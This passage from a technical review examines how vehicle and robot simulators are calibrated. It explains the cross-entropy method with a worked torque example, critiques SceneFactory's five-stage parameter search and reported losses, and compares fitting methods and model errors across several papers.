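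Here $g_{i,t}$ is the change in the motion at step $t$ for a small change in parameter $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and the numbers $c_j$ combine the effects of the other parameters to match the effect of parameter $i$ as closely as possible. For the path of a car in a steady circle, $S_i$ is zero for both cornering stiffnesses at any speed, because a change in one can always offset a change in the other. The method of Shin and colleagues divides a ten-second motion into five segments and scores each parameter by the segment that isolates it best. It then searches for commands that leave no parameter with a low score.

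They tested it on simulated robots, where the true parameters are known, and measured the error as a percentage of each parameter's search range.

| Robot | Parameters | Ordinary movement commands | Earlier method for choosing motions | Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 50 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Humanoid | 68 | 10.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Small drone | 17 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

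The earlier method comes from *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025). It reduces the total uncertainty over all parameters, so strong motion can make up for poor separation. On the drone, a third method targeting the least certain combination of parameters did best, with 1.6%.

Shin and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Without the step that stops more vigorous motion alone from raising the score, the error on the four-legged robot rose from 7.3% to 22.7%, higher than with ordinary walking. This suggests that simply driving a car harder may be a poor way to calibrate its model.

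Next they trained walking policies with each set of fitted parameters and ran them on the simulated four-legged robot with the true parameters. Policies trained with uncalibrated parameters fell in 22% of runs. Calibration on ordinary movements gave most of the improvement, cutting falls to 2.6% of runs, and calibration on chosen movements cut them to 0.7%.

The advantage was smaller on a real humanoid. Compared with the uncalibrated model, the chosen motions reduced prediction error on held-out recordings by 14.4%, ordinary motions by 11.9%, and the earlier method by 10.0%. Shin and colleagues say that control of the real robot improved only to a limited extent, possibly because only some of the parameters could be identified from its onboard sensor data. Choosing better motions also doesn't reduce the errors in a real simulator that no parameter can correct.

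#### Road tests

For cars, researchers have applied the same approach mostly to motion in a straight line. *Fisher Identifiability Analysis of Longitudinal Vehicle Dynamics* (2020) concludes that roads with more varied slopes give better estimates of mass, air drag and rolling resistance, because a hill adds a force that, unlike drag, is proportional to the car's weight. On a flat road at constant speed, a recording shows only the sum of drag and rolling resistance. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) designs the drive itself to estimate a single parameter, the mass, and neither paper covers cornering.

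Engineers have traditionally fitted tyre curves offline, from steady manoeuvres, according to *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing* (2026). Newer methods fit the curves while the car is racing, but the result depends heavily on the search's starting values because the loss has many local minima.

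## The cross-entropy search

Zhu and colleagues fitted SceneFactory's twenty parameters with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples candidate parameter sets at random, simulates each one, keeps the best few and samples again around them. CEM needs only the simulated motion. SceneFactory's PhysX solver does not return derivatives, which measure how the motion would change with each parameter, so a search cannot use them to find the downhill direction. Even with derivatives, a search that starts from one guess and always moves downhill stops at the first low point it reaches, which may not be the lowest.

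### Why contacts make gradients unreliable

A program can estimate the missing derivatives by changing each parameter slightly in turn and rerunning the simulation. With 20 parameters, each step of the search takes 21 simulations, which a graphics processor can easily run in parallel. The harder problem is that derivatives can mislead when tyres lock, slide or leave the ground. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that compute derivatives and describes three obstacles that contact creates, all of which can arise when a car brakes.

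A tyre either sticks or slides, and the derivative changes abruptly at the switch. More brake torque shortens the stop until the wheel locks, after which adding torque has no effect. A small parameter change can also alter the order of events, such as which wheel locks first, and this may make the loss jump. Some derivatives are zero because the outcome no longer depends on the parameter. Shu and colleagues give the example of a ball that comes to rest at the same position on a table whatever height it fell from.

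Random sampling solves some of these problems. If the current guess locks all four wheels, the derivative for brake torque is zero, but a wide sample will include cars with weaker brakes whose wheels keep turning, and their losses will differ. Sampling cannot recover parameters that the recorded motion gives no information about, such as SceneFactory's steering torque limit.

Researchers who fit robot simulators give similar reasons. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that each evaluation of the loss requires simulating whole trajectories, which makes gradients impractical unless the simulator is differentiable, and that the loss is noisy and not smooth.

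### The algorithm

CEM keeps two numbers for each parameter $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread (standard deviation) $\sigma_j$. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw $N$ candidates. In each candidate $i$, the value of parameter $j$ comes from its own normal distribution, $x_{ij} \sim \mathcal N(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$.
2. Simulate the manoeuvres with every candidate and compute its loss, the weighted sum of squared errors described earlier.
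3. Rank the candidates by loss and keep the best $N_e$. These are the elite, $E$.
4. Replace the mean and spread of each parameter with those of the elite, but never let the spread fall below a floor $\sigma_{j,\min}$:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i\in E} x_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_j \leftarrow \max\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i\in E}(x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2},\ \sigma_{j,\min}\right)$$

5. Repeat until the budget runs out or the spreads stop shrinking.

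The formulas for the mean and spread are those in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, by Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein. To keep one lucky round from collapsing the distribution, they blend each new value with the old one, giving the new value a weight of 0.8, rather than setting a floor on the spread. Zhu and colleagues describe a floor and no blending. They keep 25% of the candidates as the elite and start with a spread of 25% of each parameter's range, with a floor of 5%.

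#### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the only unknown is the drive torque, between 0 and 2,000 N·m, and the student matches the teacher best at 1,400 N·m. To keep the arithmetic short, let the loss be $((T-1400)/100)^2$ for a torque $T$. With SceneFactory's settings, the search starts in the middle of the range, at 1,000 N·m, with a spread of 500 N·m and a floor of 100 N·m. Eight candidates give two elites, shown in bold.

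| Round 1: torque (N·m) | Loss | Round 2: torque (N·m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 110.3 | 1,160 | 5.8 |
| 610 | 62.4 | 1,230 | 2.9 |
| 800 | 36.0 | 1,290 | 1.2 |
| 940 | 21.2 | 1,350 | 0.25 |
| 1,130 | 7.3 | **1,390** | 0.01 |
| **1,220** | 3.2 | **1,440** | 0.16 |
| **1,500** | 1.0 | 1,500 | 1.0 |
| 1,790 | 15.2 | 1,600 | 4.0 |

The first round's elites have a mean of 1,360 and lie 140 on either side of it, so the second round samples around 1,360 with a spread of 140. The second round's elites have a mean of 1,415 and a spread of 25. The floor raises the spread to 100, so a third round would sample around 1,415 with a spread of 100.

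The floor keeps the search from narrowing too early around a wrong torque, though it seems unnecessary in this example, where the search has already come within 15 N·m of the answer. If the two best torques in the first round had been 1,490 and 1,510 N·m, their spread would have been 10. Without a floor, the second round would then have sampled almost entirely between 1,470 and 1,530, and the right answer would have been ten spreads away instead of one. Because of the floor, the candidates keep scattering by about 100 N·m however long the search runs, so it makes sense to keep the best candidate found rather than the final mean. SceneFactory's search passes the best configuration of each stage on to the next.

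### Where the name comes from

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate very small probabilities. According to *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), Reuven Rubinstein published an adaptive algorithm for rare events in random networks in 1997, and soon found that a simple modification let it solve optimisation problems too. In one of the tutorial's examples, the shortest route through a network of five links with random lengths exceeds a given length about once in 75,000 trials. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples and about 6,350 seconds to estimate that probability to within 3%. The cross-entropy method shifted the sampling towards long routes, corrected for the shift, and reached the same precision in about three seconds.

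Optimisation fits the same scheme because a very good parameter set is also a rare event. Let $f_0$ be the distribution from which the search currently samples, and $\gamma$ a loss that only the best candidates beat. The ideal distribution to sample from next is $g$, which is $f_0$ restricted to candidates with a loss below $\gamma$. No formula for $g$ exists, so the method looks for the normal distribution $f$ closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler distance:

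$$D(g,f) = \int g(x)\ln g(x)\,dx - \int g(x)\ln f(x)\,dx$$

The first integral does not depend on $f$. Minimising the distance therefore means minimising $-\int g\ln f$, which *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) calls the cross-entropy. De Boer and colleagues use that name for the distance itself. The elite are samples from $g$, so an average over them can stand in for the integral, and the task becomes to maximise, for each parameter,

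$$\sum_{i\in E}\left(-\ln\sigma - \frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to zero gives the mean and spread of the elite. This is the update in step 4, apart from the floor.

### SceneFactory's five stages

Zhu and colleagues split their search into five stages. Their appendix gives a population of 24 candidates and a total of 320 trials, where a trial is one candidate tested on the manoeuvres of its stage. It does not give the number of rounds, so the last column shows the number of trials divided by 24.

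| Stage | Parameters | Manoeuvres | Trials | Rounds of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | Drive and brake torques, wheel mass and inertia | 17 | 96 | 4 |
| Steering | Steering gains, suspension, damping terms | 121 | 64 | 2.7 |
| Surface | Friction scales for three surfaces | 1 | 48 | 2 |
| Joint refinement | All 20, within 18% of their full range | 139 | 64 | 2.7 |
| Brake preservation | Longitudinal parameters again, within 10% | 17 | 48 | 2 |

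The main text of the same paper describes the search differently, with 325 trials and populations of 49 to 97. These "populations" are probably the total trials of each stage plus one extra run, perhaps of the configuration inherited from the stage before. Adding one to each stage's trials gives 97, 65, 49, 65 and 49, which sum to 325. If the figures were actual population sizes, each stage would have about one round, and a CEM search with one round is only random sampling that keeps the best result.

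#### What staging gains

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why splitting the parameters helps. Suppose that within the sampled region the loss rises steadily with each of 20 parameters, and that all of them matter equally. In one round of 24 candidates, the average of the six best shifts each parameter in the right direction by about 0.27 of its spread. Random noise shifts it by about 0.4, in either direction. With only five parameters, the useful shift is about 0.55, which is larger than the noise. More rounds would average out the noise, but the joint refinement has fewer than three.

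Staging also lets the search fit each group of parameters to a motion that reveals their values. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) uses a similar staged search for a small uncrewed boat, with 256 parallel simulations. It fits forward drag and thrust to a run straight ahead, reverse thrust to a run in reverse, yaw inertia and yaw damping to a turn, and sideways damping to a zigzag. The search starts from physics-based estimates and may move at most 30% away from them. After each run it locks the parameters it has found, whereas SceneFactory's search reopens all 20 parameters in its fourth stage, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.

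#### What staging risks

A stage that cannot change the parameters fitted earlier can only compensate for errors in them. The straight-line runs cannot separate wheel mass from drive and brake torque, so the first stage picks a combination partly by chance. The second stage then tunes steering and damping with that wheel mass fixed. If the wheel mass is wrong, the steering gain that fits the turns well may be wrong too, and a narrow refinement around both values may never correct them.

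CEM with a separate spread for each parameter handles this kind of trade-off poorly. Kroese and colleagues tested it on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem whose low values lie along a narrow curved valley, because each variable has to stay close to the square of the one before it. With ten variables and 1,000 candidates per round, the search got stuck at a value of about 7.5, although the true minimum is zero, and repeated runs got stuck at other values. The spreads had shrunk before the search could move along the valley. Their remedy was to shrink the spreads more slowly. With their settings, the weight on the newly computed spread falls from 0.7 in the first round to about 0.3 in the tenth. A search of two to four rounds is too short for such gradual shrinking.

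The parameters interact, since the joint refinement changed the braking enough that the last stage had to restore it. But the last stage replays only the 17 straight-line runs. Any change it makes to the brake torques or wheels also affects braking in a turn, which those runs don't test.

#### How small the budget is

The search estimates the spread of every parameter from six elites, including all 20 in the refinement. A spread estimated from six samples is typically off by about 30%. Kroese and colleagues used 100 candidates per parameter, which would mean 2,000 per round for SceneFactory's refinement, although they also required far more precision than a car model needs. *Scenario-driven optimization of passive vehicle suspensions* (2026) also uses CEM and settles on 75 candidates, with the top 10% as elites.

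Computing time does not justify such a small search. If every trial runs all the manoeuvres of its stage, the five stages total 19,136 simulated manoeuvres. Assuming each manoeuvre lasts five seconds and the simulator runs at SceneFactory's training speed of 19,250 steps per second, they would take about two and a half minutes. With 2,000 candidates per round, the same search would take about three and a half hours, which is still short for something a research group does once per vehicle.

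### Other ways to fit a vehicle model

The alternatives differ mainly in what they need from the simulator and in how many runs they can afford.

| Method | What it needs | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Known equations, and a fair starting guess if they are nonlinear | Few parameters and good measurements |
| CEM | Only a loss for each candidate | Cheap parallel simulation, rough losses |
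| CMA-ES | Only a ranking of the candidates | Parameters that trade off, with enough rounds to learn how |
| Bayesian optimisation | A loss, and a statistical model that predicts it for untried candidates | Few parameters, expensive runs |
| Differentiable simulation | Usable derivatives for every step of the simulator | Many parameters and smooth motion |
| Methods that return a distribution | A model of the noise, or many simulated examples | Finding out which parameters the data leave open |

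#### Least squares

When the equations are simple, as for the Nissan Leaf's cornering stiffnesses, one formula gives the answer without a search. With nonlinear equations, a solver has to improve a guess step by step. *Optimization-Based System Identification and Moving Horizon Estimation Using Low-Cost Sensors* (2024) did this for a miniature car, starting from the parameters of a related one. On data not used in the fit, the typical position error after two seconds of open-loop driving fell from 24 cm to 9 cm. CEM would probably need many more simulations to reach the same answer on this kind of problem.

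The starting guess matters, though, as it does when tyre curves are fitted during a race. *Parameter estimation for lateral dynamic tire models using empirical inertial data* fitted a single-track model to recorded sideways acceleration and yaw rate, and tried genetic algorithms instead of a gradient-based solver to depend less on the starting guess. Like CEM, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates.

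#### CMA-ES

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It is the closest relative of CEM, and robotics researchers seem to prefer it for fitting simulators; Shin and colleagues also used it. Both methods sample from a normal distribution and move it towards the best candidates. As *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (2026) describes it, CMA-ES samples from $\mathcal N(\mathbf m, \sigma^2\mathbf C)$ and updates the mean with weights $w_i$ that favour the best of the elite:

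$$\mathbf m \leftarrow \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathbf x_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The most important difference for a car is the matrix $\mathbf C$, which describes how the parameters vary together. If the good candidates tend to combine heavy wheels with high torque, CMA-ES learns to sample that combination more often, whereas CEM with separate spreads samples the two parameters independently. With 20 parameters, $\mathbf C$ has 210 distinct entries, and learning them takes many rounds, so the advantage would probably be small in a stage of 64 trials.

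#### Differentiable simulation

Gonultas, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison on a wheeled vehicle, in *System Identification and Control of Front-Steered Ackermann Vehicles through Differentiable Physics*. They wrote a differentiable simulator for a 1:10 scale car and fitted four parameters to recordings of the real car driving in circles at 1 m/s. The gradient-based fit converged in far fewer iterations than CMA-ES, averaged over five random starts each. The table gives the fitted values for the standard tyres, with the published values for this car as the reference.

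| | Reference | Gradient-based | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity to front axle (m) | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.127 |
| Centre of gravity to rear axle (m) | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Front stiffness coefficient (1/rad) | 4.73 | 5.91 | 7.44 |
| Rear stiffness coefficient (1/rad) | 5.55 | 4.77 | 6.15 |

The gradient-based values are off by 12% on average and those of CMA-ES by 25%, but this is weaker evidence for the gradient-based method than it seems. Driving in slow circles mostly determines the wheelbase, which CMA-ES estimated slightly more accurately, at 0.321 m against 0.313 m for a true value of 0.330 m. The gradient-based method's lower average error comes from parameters that the manoeuvre barely constrains. When Gonultas and colleagues wrapped the tyres in slippery tape, the fitted stiffness should have dropped on both axles, but in the gradient-based fit it dropped at the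 front and rose at the rear.

Their model is also a set of smooth equations with no wheel contacts. Shu and colleagues review evidence that gradient-free methods can do better where contact makes derivatives unhelpful. Some of that evidence comes from policy training, where *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) proved that averaging a simulator's own derivatives over random samples can give a biased gradient estimate when the outcome has jumps. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), found that this bias is the main source of error near a jump. Estimates from outcomes alone avoided the bias but were noisier with few samples, so the paper's method switches between the two kinds of estimate.

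#### Methods that return a distribution

A search returns one best parameter set, but Goblirsch and colleagues used stochastic variational inference, which returns a mean and an uncertainty for each of the four Magic Formula parameters, together with their correlations. The method adjusts a normal distribution over the parameters until it fits the measured tyre forces as well as possible without straying too far from prior assumptions. They compared it with Nelder–Mead, an older search that doesn't use gradients. On the race car's data, both methods fitted the tyre curve well and differed only slightly, at high slip on the rear axle. On the synthetic data with too little slip, both misjudged the parameters, but only variational inference reported a large uncertainty, which would have warned its user.

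The spread left at the end of a CEM search is not such an uncertainty, because it shrinks even for a parameter that has no effect on the loss, such as the brake split in the straight-line runs before any wheel locks. The elite are a random draw for that parameter, and the spread of six random draws, by the formula above, is on average 13% smaller than the spread of the distribution they came from. The spread therefore tends to shrink every round, although the loss gives no information about the parameter.

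Variational inference needs a formula for how likely each measurement is under given parameters, which a physics engine does not supply. Simulation-based inference avoids this by learning from many simulated runs. *ASBI* (2025) argues that earlier versions suit robot simulators poorly because it is hard to know whether an observation contains information about the parameters. It proposes letting the robot choose actions that produce informative data.

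#### When the budget decides

Zhong, Fu and colleagues (2016) applied CEM to models of how drivers follow the car ahead a decade before SceneFactory, in *A cross-entropy method and probabilistic sensitivity analysis framework*. They also avoided gradients because of local minima. They cite an earlier comparison of search methods over 42 experiments, in which a genetic algorithm did best overall and simulated annealing worst, but the ranking changed with the parameters, the error measure and the quality of the data.

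Which search does better also depends on the time available. *Improving the Intelligent Driver Model by Incorporating Vehicle Dynamics* (2024) tested two population-based searches on 33 recorded drives. After 50 rounds, differential evolution had the lower error on 28 of the drives. The genetic algorithm, with a larger population, needed 174 rounds on average to overtake it and finished 8.6% better. At the reported time per round, 50 rounds of differential evolution take about half an hour per drive, while 174 rounds of the genetic algorithm take nearly five hours.

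Black-box searches of any kind do poorly with very few rounds. In *Vid2Sid*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several of them, including Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES, ten rounds to fit simulators of a robot finger and a soft tentacle. When the target was a simulation with known parameters, the searches' estimates were off by 28% to 98% on average. A vision-language model that watched videos of the simulated and target motions and suggested changes was off by less than 13%. Qiu and colleagues then put the tentacle under water, where the choice of search method mattered less than the limits of the simulator, which leaves out turbulence and other flow effects.

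## How close the fitted model comes to its reference

The losses below are the lowest that any candidate reached in each of the five stages of SceneFactory's search, measured on the same runs used for fitting in that stage.

| Stage | Runs | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | 17 | 5.29 |
| Steering | 121 | 170.6 |
| Surface | 1 | 55.4 |
| Joint refinement | 139 | 150.2 |
| Brake preservation | 17 | 3.69 |

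Zhu and colleagues give no errors in metres and no loss for the student before calibration, so the reader cannot tell from these figures how much the search improved the simulated car. They also report no held-out test, since the joint refinement used all 139 manoeuvres.

### From losses to metres

The losses still limit how large the errors can be. Each loss is a sum of squared errors, including the squared distance between student and teacher in the final frame, which has a weight of 1.5. Since none of the terms can be negative, that distance cannot exceed $\sqrt{L/1.5}$ for a run with loss $L$. The conversions that follow are not in the paper.

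They depend on whether a stage's loss is a sum over its runs or an average. Zhu and colleagues define the loss for a single run only, but their figures point to an average. Weighting the first three stages by their number of runs gives

$$\frac{17\times 5.29 + 121\times 170.6 + 1\times 55.4}{139} = 149.6,$$

and the joint refinement, which ran on all 139 manoeuvres, reached 150.2. If the losses were sums, the first three would add up to 231.3, and the refinement would have landed within half a percent of the average by coincidence.

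If the losses are averages, the joint search over all twenty parameters found no better fit than the separate stages had. It may still have repaired some damage, because the surface stage also adjusts the friction of dry asphalt, which could have worsened the fit to the steering runs before the joint search began.

The next table shows how large the typical (root-mean-square) error could be for each term of the loss if that term made up the whole loss. The calculation treats the terms as averages and uses metres, seconds and an assumed wheel radius of 0.33 m.

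| Error | Steering runs | Surface run | Straight-line runs, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the end of the run | 10.7 m | 6.1 m | 1.6 m |
| Position throughout the run | 13.1 m | 7.4 m | 1.9 m |
| Speed at the end of the run | 15.1 m/s | 8.6 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Wheel speed throughout, measured at the tread | 19.3 m/s | 11.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |

These are upper bounds, and the real errors must be smaller because several terms contribute to the loss. The bounds in the surface column are valid whether the losses are sums or averages over runs, since that stage has only one run. If the losses are sums, the typical final error in the steering runs is at most 1.0 m.

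A modest error is enough to bring the position loss near its ceiling. At 20 m/s, a student that turns 0.04 radians per second too fast ends up 10 m to the side after five seconds and has a loss of about 170. In a ten-second run, an error of 0.01 radians per second has the same effect. Zhu and colleagues do not give the length of the runs, so the same loss could come from a student that steers badly in short runs or fairly well in long ones. In the straight-line runs, driving 0.28 m/s too fast for five seconds would put the car 1.4 m ahead and account for the final loss of 3.69.

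Errors other than position could also explain part of the steering loss. The loss rises a lot when wheels lock or spin in one car but not the other, as the earlier arithmetic on braking showed. If Zhu and colleagues measured angles in degrees, a typical heading error of 21 degrees would account for the entire loss of 170.6. An average position error of several metres seems the most likely explanation, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

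The steering loss is 32 times the loss of the first straight-line stage, probably because the student's damping force poorly approximates a slipping tyre in gentle cornering. A search can find the parameters that fit best, but it can't remove a mismatch caused by the form of the damping force.

The brake-preservation stage came after the refinement, so the steering loss of 150.2 is for a slightly earlier version of the car model. The paper gives no steering loss for the version used to train policies.

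### Fitted values against physics

If the twenty parameters described a car, each would have a value that an engineer would find plausible. The CarSim car that the same laboratory used for *muSync-GS* can serve as a comparison. Its total mass is 1,308 kg, while SceneFactory's student has a mass of about 1,950 kg including its wheels.

| Quantity, for one wheel | SceneFactory's fitted value | CarSim car |
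|---|---|---|
| Spring stiffness | 1,081 N/m | 13,500 N/m |
| Damper strength | 2,764 N·s/m | 1,960 N·s/m |
| Mass | 37.5 kg | 27 kg, with the parts that move with the wheel |
| Rotational inertia | about 2.2 kg m², if the wheel is a solid disc | 1.2 kg m² |

The wheel values are high but possible, unlike the suspension values. The student's spring would sag by four metres, and its damper is about twice as strong as it would need to be to stop the body from bouncing at all. With these values, a corner of the car dropped onto its spring would cover less than a quarter of the distance to its resting height in 0.8 seconds. Yet Zhu and colleagues ignore collision readings for only the first 0.8 seconds after placing a car, and report that this is long enough for the suspension to settle. The joint must therefore rest on an end stop, as suggested earlier, or carry a preload, a built-in force that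 holds the body up without compressing the spring. In either case, the fitted number no longer describes how the car rides.

The fitted yaw damping is also too weak to matter, as the earlier comparison with Aertssen and colleagues' Nissan Leaf showed. The sideways damping coefficient would be more informative, because it stands in for most of the cornering behaviour, but Zhu and colleagues do not publish it. They also omit the centre of mass position and the friction scales. Without these values, a reader cannot work out how much the fitted car understeers.

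If the torques apply to each wheel, the student accelerates at 1.8 m/s² on full throttle and brakes at 6.2 m/s² on full brake. It would take more than 15 seconds to reach 100 km/h, which is slow for a car. The braking deceleration is about 63% of the maximum at a friction coefficient of 1.0, so on dry asphalt the wheels would not lock even at full brake unless the centre of mass is unusually high. The straight-line runs therefore do not determine the front-rear brake split.

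### How parameters absorb other errors

A parameter is non-identifiable if the recorded motion does not determine its value. During a search, it drifts to whatever value happens to cancel some other error in the model.

SceneFactory's steering limit may be an example. Zhu and colleagues' main text gives 30 degrees for both of the simulator's cars, but their list of fitted values gives 25.8 degrees for the physics-based one. The steering command multiplies this limit, so the lower value reduces the steering angle by 14% at every command. In a Leaf, understeer reduces the curvature of a turn by 14% at about 8 m/s. A search could therefore lower the limit to imitate understeer that the student's wheels do not produce, but the effect would be too strong below that speed and too weak above it. The recorded steering angle would show the mismatch, but it has almost no influence on the fit. At half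 the full command, the two limits give steering angles about two degrees apart, which adds less than 0.0001 to a loss of 170 if angles are in radians.

The fitted parameters also compensate for error caused by the time step. At each physics step, SceneFactory computes a steering torque from the wheel's current angle and speed and holds it for 1/120 of a second, though the real torque would change during that time. With the fitted gains, and the wheel treated as a thin disc, the front wheels approach the commanded angle at a rate of about 19 per second, compared with 21 per second if the equations were solved exactly. CEM chose the gains that gave the best motion with this delay included. At 240 steps per second, the same gains would make the steering about 6% quicker.

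*IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation* (2026) gives a condition that avoids some of this confusion in tyre fitting. Front and rear axle grip must affect the measured signals in linearly independent ways. Sideways acceleration and yaw acceleration together meet this condition if the car corners hard enough. With only one of them, extra force at the front can hide missing force at the rear. SceneFactory's calibration records both the path and the yaw rate, but its loss gives the yaw rate very little weight if angles are in radians.

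It is sometimes useful for a fitted parameter to absorb a modelling error, as when the Leaf's front stiffness includes the flex of the steering system. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) fitted a race car's unknown tyre and suspension parameters directly to recorded closed-loop driving at Monza. Values fitted this way work well in conditions like those of the fit, but in other conditions the error changes and the fixed correction no longer matches it.

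### Errors measured on real vehicles

Aertssen and colleagues measured how far three models drift from the real Leaf. Every 0.1 seconds they started each model from the car's measured state, fed it the measured steering and changes in speed, and let it run for five seconds. The table gives the typical sideways error over those five seconds, in metres.

| Manoeuvre | Kinematic | Dynamic, linear tyres | Dynamic, Magic Formula tyres |
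|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight at 4 m/s | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Circle at 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Circle at 4 m/s² | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Circle at 6 m/s² | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Circle, then braking to a standstill | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| U-turns at 4 to 6 m/s | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Road at 16 m/s, then a roundabout | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

In most manoeuvres the dynamic models were two to six times more accurate than the kinematic one, both sideways and along the path. The kinematic model's error rose quickly with lateral acceleration, growing sevenfold between the circles at 1.5 and 6 m/s², from less than half a metre to about the width of a traffic lane.

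At 6 m/s², the linear tyre model was more accurate than the full tyre curve. The two differ by only about 100 N per axle, roughly 2% of the cornering force, but that was enough to make the full curve's sideways error 50% larger. The friction value carried over from the laboratory rig is a likely cause. Aertssen and colleagues conclude that each added parameter is another possible source of error.

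The test is only partly independent of the fit, because the tyre stiffnesses also come from driving data. Only the hardest circle lies outside the range of the fit. Even so, the table gives a model's error in metres against a real car for each manoeuvre, which SceneFactory's losses do not.

*Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) replayed a driver's inputs, recorded at the Thunderhill West race track, through a vehicle model with load transfer and a combined limit on braking and cornering. The simulated path stayed within 45 cm of the real one.

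#### R-CARLA's 42%

In *R-CARLA*, Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) compared a model with a vehicle over whole laps instead of by replaying inputs. They replaced CARLA's physics with a dynamic single-track model with Pacejka tyres but kept its simulated sensors. The same autonomous racing software then drove a half-scale go-kart on a real track and in a simulated copy of that track. They report that the new dynamics reduce the sim-to-real gap by 42%.

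The table gives the numbers behind the figure. Each entry is the difference between the simulated lap and the real one. Lateral deviation is how far the kart strays from its planned line.

| Measure | CARLA's own physics | Single-track model | Single-track model, exact position supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 5.48 s | 1.03 s | 0.46 s |
| Largest lateral deviation | 1.12 m | 0.73 m | 1.17 m |
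| Average lateral deviation | 0.21 m | 0.18 m | 0.54 m |

The reductions from the first column to the second are 81%, 34% and 11%, with an unweighted average of 42%. Most of that average comes from lap time. The average deviation, which is the best indicator of the three for whether the kart drives in the right place, hardly improved.

In the third column, the racing software received the kart's exact simulated position instead of estimating it from simulated sensors. Lap time came closer still to reality, but both deviations matched it less well than with CARLA's own physics. If Brunner and colleagues had averaged the three percentages in this column, the gap would have grown by about a quarter. The comparison is unfair because the CARLA laps included position estimates, but it suggests that errors in the simulated position estimates, rather than the vehicle model, produced much of the agreement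 on lateral deviation. The result also comes from one kart on one track, and CARLA's physics were made for road cars.

### Held-out tests against a detailed simulator

*muSync-GS*, from largely the same group as SceneFactory, includes the kind of check that SceneFactory lacks. The developers calibrated 40 parameters of its simplified car model on 19 CarSim runs, kept them fixed, and then simulated 12 further runs with new rain and snow levels, brake commands, speed humps and dips.

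| Typical error | 19 runs used for fitting | 12 held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.023 m/s | 0.027 m/s |
| Pitch | 0.041° | 0.059° |
| Wheel slip ratio | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Load on a wheel | 25.5 N | 26.6 N |

The errors grew on the new runs, and wheel slip error nearly doubled, though the mix of manoeuvres also differs between the two sets. All the errors remain small. In the worst case, light rain at 5 mm per hour, the simplified car's stopping distance from 60 km/h was off by 0.28 m, roughly 1%. At this rain level, the model had to interpolate between two calibrated levels whose tyre settings differ a lot.

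The test covers only straight-line runs, most of which change one thing and keep the same vehicle and tyres. On a real car, an Audi Q7, the developers checked only the nose dive in the first half second of braking. They found 140 braking episodes in three recorded drives and kept 14 that met their criteria for straight driving and clean signals. They fitted the car's parameters on two drives and predicted the nose dive in the third. The typical pitch error was 0.06 degrees. The correlation with measurements was 0.90 for pitch but only 0.56 for the speed at which the nose dips. These figures do not measure the Audi's stopping distance.

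*TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added steering. Its vehicle model has four wheels, each with its own tyre forces and friction limit, and was fitted on development runs. On held-out runs with steering, the model's sideways position typically differed from CarSim's by 0.035 to 0.11 m. SceneFactory's published figures are consistent with errors up to a hundred times larger, but that is an upper bound and the manoeuvres are different.

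#### Where the errors gather

An average over many runs can hide a few large errors. *Beyond Planning* (2026) calibrated a model to a car in CARLA 0.9.15 and sorted its held-out position errors after one second by what the car was doing.

| Situation | Error after one second |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 0.057 m |
| Late commands | 0.151 m |
| Hills | 0.180 m |
| Hard cornering | 0.222 m |
| Pulling away | 0.257 m |
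| Gear shifts | 0.411 m |
| Braking at low speed, with wheels locking | 0.585 m |

The model's error is ten times larger in low-speed braking, such as when a car stops behind a stationary vehicle or at a crossing, than in ordinary driving. A test of emergency stops therefore relies on the model where it is least accurate, even if the average error is small.

The first calibration used constant inputs, steering steps and coasting on a flat road. When the first controller drove the car, its commands revealed four sources of error in the calibrated model, and the developers had to re-estimate some parameters. A driving policy produces its own mixture of commands, which scripted calibration manoeuvres may not have covered.

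Changing the place can have a similar effect. *DELTA* (2026) fitted models on one race track, tested them on another, and compared them with plain extrapolation, which uses no vehicle model. After two seconds, the physics-based model's position error was 51% larger than that of extrapolation. One learned model's error was 245% larger, and another version's was 74% larger. The physics-based model beat extrapolation every time when it was fitted and tested on the same track, so a check on that track alone would have made it look useful for both.

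### Learned corrections

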